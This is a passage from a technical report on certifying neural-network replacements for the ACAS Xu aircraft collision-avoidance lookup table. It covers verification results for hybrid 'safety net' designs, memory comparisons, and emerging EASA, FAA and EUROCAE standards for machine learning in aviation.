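Damour, De Grancey and colleagues designed such a replacement in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). Neural networks give most of the advice. A "safety net" stores pieces of the original table for situations where the networks' advice might differ from the table's. Every second, a check module looks up the current situation and selects either the networks or the safety net.

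To find the exceptions, the team divided the input space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. A box passes if every advisory the network gives inside it matches the table's advisory at one or more of the corners. For example, if the table advises a strong left turn at all the corners, the network must advise one throughout the box. DeepPoly, a fast bound-propagation tool, settled 77% to 79% of the boxes in about 15 minutes. Reluplex and another solver took 48 to 63 hours on the rest. Boxes without a proof went into the safety net.

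The team tried this with networks of the same shape as the public ones, with slightly deeper ones, and with networks whose layers narrow towards the output:

| Networks | Weights and biases in all 45 | Same advisory as the table | Boxes proved | Boxes in the safety net | Memory (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public shape | 598,725 | 93.2% | 92.1% | 24,057 | 3.0 |
| Deeper | 713,475 | 95.4% | 97.7% | 6,912 | 3.0 |
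| Narrowing | 1,270,305 | 95.8% | 99.5% | 1,664 | 5.1 |

The full table takes up 4 gigabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. (Damour and colleagues report 103 to 218 megabytes for the hybrid, but they seem to have multiplied by 45 twice. At 4 bytes each, 713,475 numbers take up 2.9 megabytes. The memory figures above also leave out the advice stored for each box, which would add little.)

The agreement rates make the networks look better than they are, because at long range the lookup table almost always gives "clear of conflict". At the shortest ranges, the networks in the table above gave the same advisory as the lookup table only 68% to 76% of the time. Damour and colleagues point out that the advisories' scores are very close together at these ranges.

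The proofs cover only a small part of the input space, in which both aircraft are at the same altitude, the ownship flies at 438 feet per second and the intruder flies at 414. This part is divided into 304,000 boxes. Including all speeds would give about 36.8 million, apparently 304,000 for each of 121 combinations of speed ranges. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, because slower aircraft get similar advice. A proof would need this to hold every time, and in three of Bak and Tran's four published failures the ownship was flying at 140 feet per second or less.

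Checking the other speeds would be slow but feasible. If each combination took the same 56 hours as the narrowing networks did, the job would take about 280 days on the same hardware, and several machines could share it. If boxes failed at the same rate, the safety net would hold about 200,000 of them. Each box would now have five dimensions and need 40 bytes, so the total would be 8 megabytes. Both estimates are probably too low, since a range of speeds is harder to prove than a single speed.

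Even where a box passes, the hybrid may not match the table exactly. In 13% of the boxes, the table gives different advisories at different corners, and the network can pass by giving any of them anywhere in the box. It could advise a strong right turn at a corner where the table advises a strong left, if the table advises a strong right at another corner.

The proof also covers only the best advisory, but ACAS Xu uses the scores of all five advisories. Two systems with the same best advisory in every situation could therefore give different advice in real traffic.

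### The argument to a certifier

Damour and colleagues presented their reasoning as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. The full version has 120 elements and follows ARP4754A, the standard for developing whole aircraft systems. Its core is:

1. The standardized table defines correct behaviour, so the network's requirement is to make the same decisions.
2. The boxes cover the whole input space, and the solvers have checked each one.
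3. Where a check failed, the system uses the stored part of the table.
4. The design therefore identifies and corrects every departure from the table.

This format replaces the vague question of whether a network is trustworthy with a long but finite list of checks. It also records doubts, called defeaters. One defeater here is that reproducing the table correctly may not be enough to validate the requirements. In response, the team planned simulations that compare the hybrid with the real table over whole encounters.

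Step 1 is weaker than Damour and colleagues suggest. They rely on authorities having recognized the tables, but the standard they cite there, DO-385/ED-256, covers ACAS Xa. ACAS Xu has its own standard, which has much less official recognition.

Several of the same researchers developed the argument further in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau et al., 2022), which presents reusable patterns for such assurance cases and applies them to ACAS Xu. They based the patterns on the draft of a new industry standard for machine learning. Some of them belonged to the group writing the standard, but they stress that the paper is their own interpretation of unfinished work.

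### An open version

Damour and colleagues did not publish their software. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built a public version at the German Aerospace Center for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, the simplified open-source systems from the previous section. They used no solvers. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network got it wrong:

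| System | Grid points | Networks correct | Networks (megabytes) | Stored exceptions (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| VerticalCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.5 | 232 |

An authority could easily repeat this check. In flight, the software rounds each situation to the nearest grid point before looking up the advice, so there are no points in between to check. However, the ACAS X tables use interpolation to give smoother advice, and the German version gives that up.

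The hybrid also saves less memory than it seems to. Christensen and colleagues compare the size of their hybrids with the full 4-gigabyte ACAS Xu table, which covers far more situations and stores a score for every advisory, while their networks reproduce only the best advisory. A plain list of the best advisories, at one byte per grid point, would take 2.2 megabytes for HorizontalCAS and 36.5 for VerticalCAS, less than the hybrid in both cases. The researchers estimate that better storage could reduce the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 21 megabytes, but storing each advisory in half a byte would reduce the plain list to 18.

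These are demonstrations. Christensen and colleagues expect each part of ACAS Xu to have about 1.2 billion states at full scale. A hybrid might save memory at that size, depending on how quickly the number of exceptions grows, which nobody has measured. A full-scale version would also have to reproduce the scores.

### The standards being written

In June 2019, EUROCAE and SAE, an American standards organisation, set up a joint working group to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground equipment, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). According to EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the draft drew extensive comments, and the group aimed to publish the standard in the third quarter of 2026. Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming in August 2026.

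Pagetti, who co-wrote both French papers, outlines the steps of the new process. Developers define the system's operating conditions, manage the data, design the model and verify it, adding safeguards where verification falls short. They then verify the version that runs on the aircraft's computer. The hybrid design fits this sequence well, because the solvers provide the verification and the stored table entries act as the safeguard. ACAS Xu has thus served as a test case for the draft, at least in the papers by members of the group.

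EASA has worked in parallel on guidance and on rules:

| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them | Published in March 2024 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Published in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act | Published in November 2025, with consultation until March 2026 |

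The concept papers are guidance rather than law. Christensen and colleagues single out three objectives in Issue 02. One requires a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data, though EASA acknowledges that the usual statistical limits are too loose for large networks. The other two require developers to verify the trained model, and then the version installed in the aircraft, against its requirements. Christensen and colleagues argue that a complete check against a table meets all three objectives, because every permitted input is in the training data. This reasoning works for a system that uses only grid points, but it would not cover a network that also gives advice between them.

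In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists verification, validation, robustness testing and monitoring in service among the evidence it expects, without mentioning formal proof. It notes that the behaviour of learned systems "may be difficult to describe fully" through requirements passed down from the system level. MLEAP, a research project for EASA, used ACAS Xu to work out how developers could define a model's operating conditions.

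In the third issue of the concept paper, the new category of advanced automation covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). An ACAS Xu that manoeuvres an unmanned aircraft without waiting for the remote pilot would probably fall into this category.

The 2025 proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, an industry standard that could therefore become the normal route to approval in Europe. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue a second proposal in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) described the agency as moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

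The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after installation, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. A compressed ACAS Xu would be a learned system, so the FAA could assess one version and know that every aircraft had the same one. But the roadmap is a plan for future work and gives manufacturers no method of showing compliance.

Until these documents are final, a manufacturer would have to agree with the authority on what evidence to provide in each case. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted some machine learning, such as a program that reads runway signs, into the existing rules up to level C. A wrong RA can cause a collision, so ACAS Xu would have to meet stricter demands.

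### Is matching the table enough?

Damour and colleagues regard the table as the requirement. They object that the ten properties Katz and colleagues tested have no explicit link to the equipment standard, and that proving a few local properties would not satisfy a certifier. Others ask for evidence about safety itself. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* argues that nobody can certify such networks unless exhaustive verification shows they are safe. Katz and colleagues likewise argue that even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous network.

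Damour and colleagues have the better argument if the network always gives the same scores as the table. It would then fail only in encounters where the table also fails, so an authority that had accepted the table could not consistently reject the network. If a safety proof then exposed a defect, the remedy would be to correct the standard for everyone, including manufacturers that use the table.

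But no published design is an exact copy. The French hybrid allows some freedom near the boundaries between advisories, the German one drops interpolation, and neither guarantees the scores. Differences that look small can still matter, as they did in the simulations of the first 45 networks. Comparison with the table can find such differences but can't show whether they are dangerous, so the manufacturer also needs evidence about whole encounters, from simulation or closed-loop proof.

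Independent safety requirements can also catch mistakes in the table itself, which comparing a network with the table would miss. The proofs about ACAS Xa caught such mistakes. The same kind of check can expose faults in a network. Cofer (2023) reported that a collision avoidance network did not turn the ownship away from an approaching intruder at the minimum permitted distance.

A regulator could reasonably ask for both a proof of how closely the network matches the table and separate evidence that the network is safe. The closer the proved match, the less safety evidence the network needs beyond what the table already has. Any solver used to produce either kind of evidence would also need checking, since even leading tools sometimes give wrong answers.

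### When there is no table

ACAS Xu is unusual because its developers had a complete list of correct answers before they trained a network. Developers of a program that finds objects in camera images have no such list. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes part of an ARP6983-style process for a real industrial system of this kind. The developers first specify the conditions in which the system will work, then build a set of images that represents those conditions, and finally choose a model that meets targets for accuracy, memory and speed.

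The evidence is then statistical again. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests, and below one in ten million takes about 30 million. The tests must also resemble real operation, and someone must know the right answer for each. Christensen and colleagues did not have to estimate an error rate for HorizontalCAS because they could check all 2.2 million inputs.

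*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) identifies seven challenges for certification, including specifying what the system should do, obtaining representative data and assessing the probability of failure. For ACAS Xu, the table largely removes the first two, because it specifies the best advisory at every grid point and supplies all the training data.

A learned collision avoidance system trained without a table would be easier to specify than a camera system. An NMAC has an exact definition, and the motion of the aircraft follows known equations, so engineers could still calculate which advisories are safe and check the network against them. The result would depend on their formal model's assumptions about pilots, sensors and intruders. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which uses ACAS Xu as an example, requires developers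 to show that such a model is valid.

Engineers have no equation for what a runway looks like to a camera. They can still add a conventional backup to a camera system, but the check module in the French design relies on a list of the situations in which the network might be wrong, and nobody can compile that list without a table. The backup therefore needs another way to recognize when to take over, such as a second sensor.
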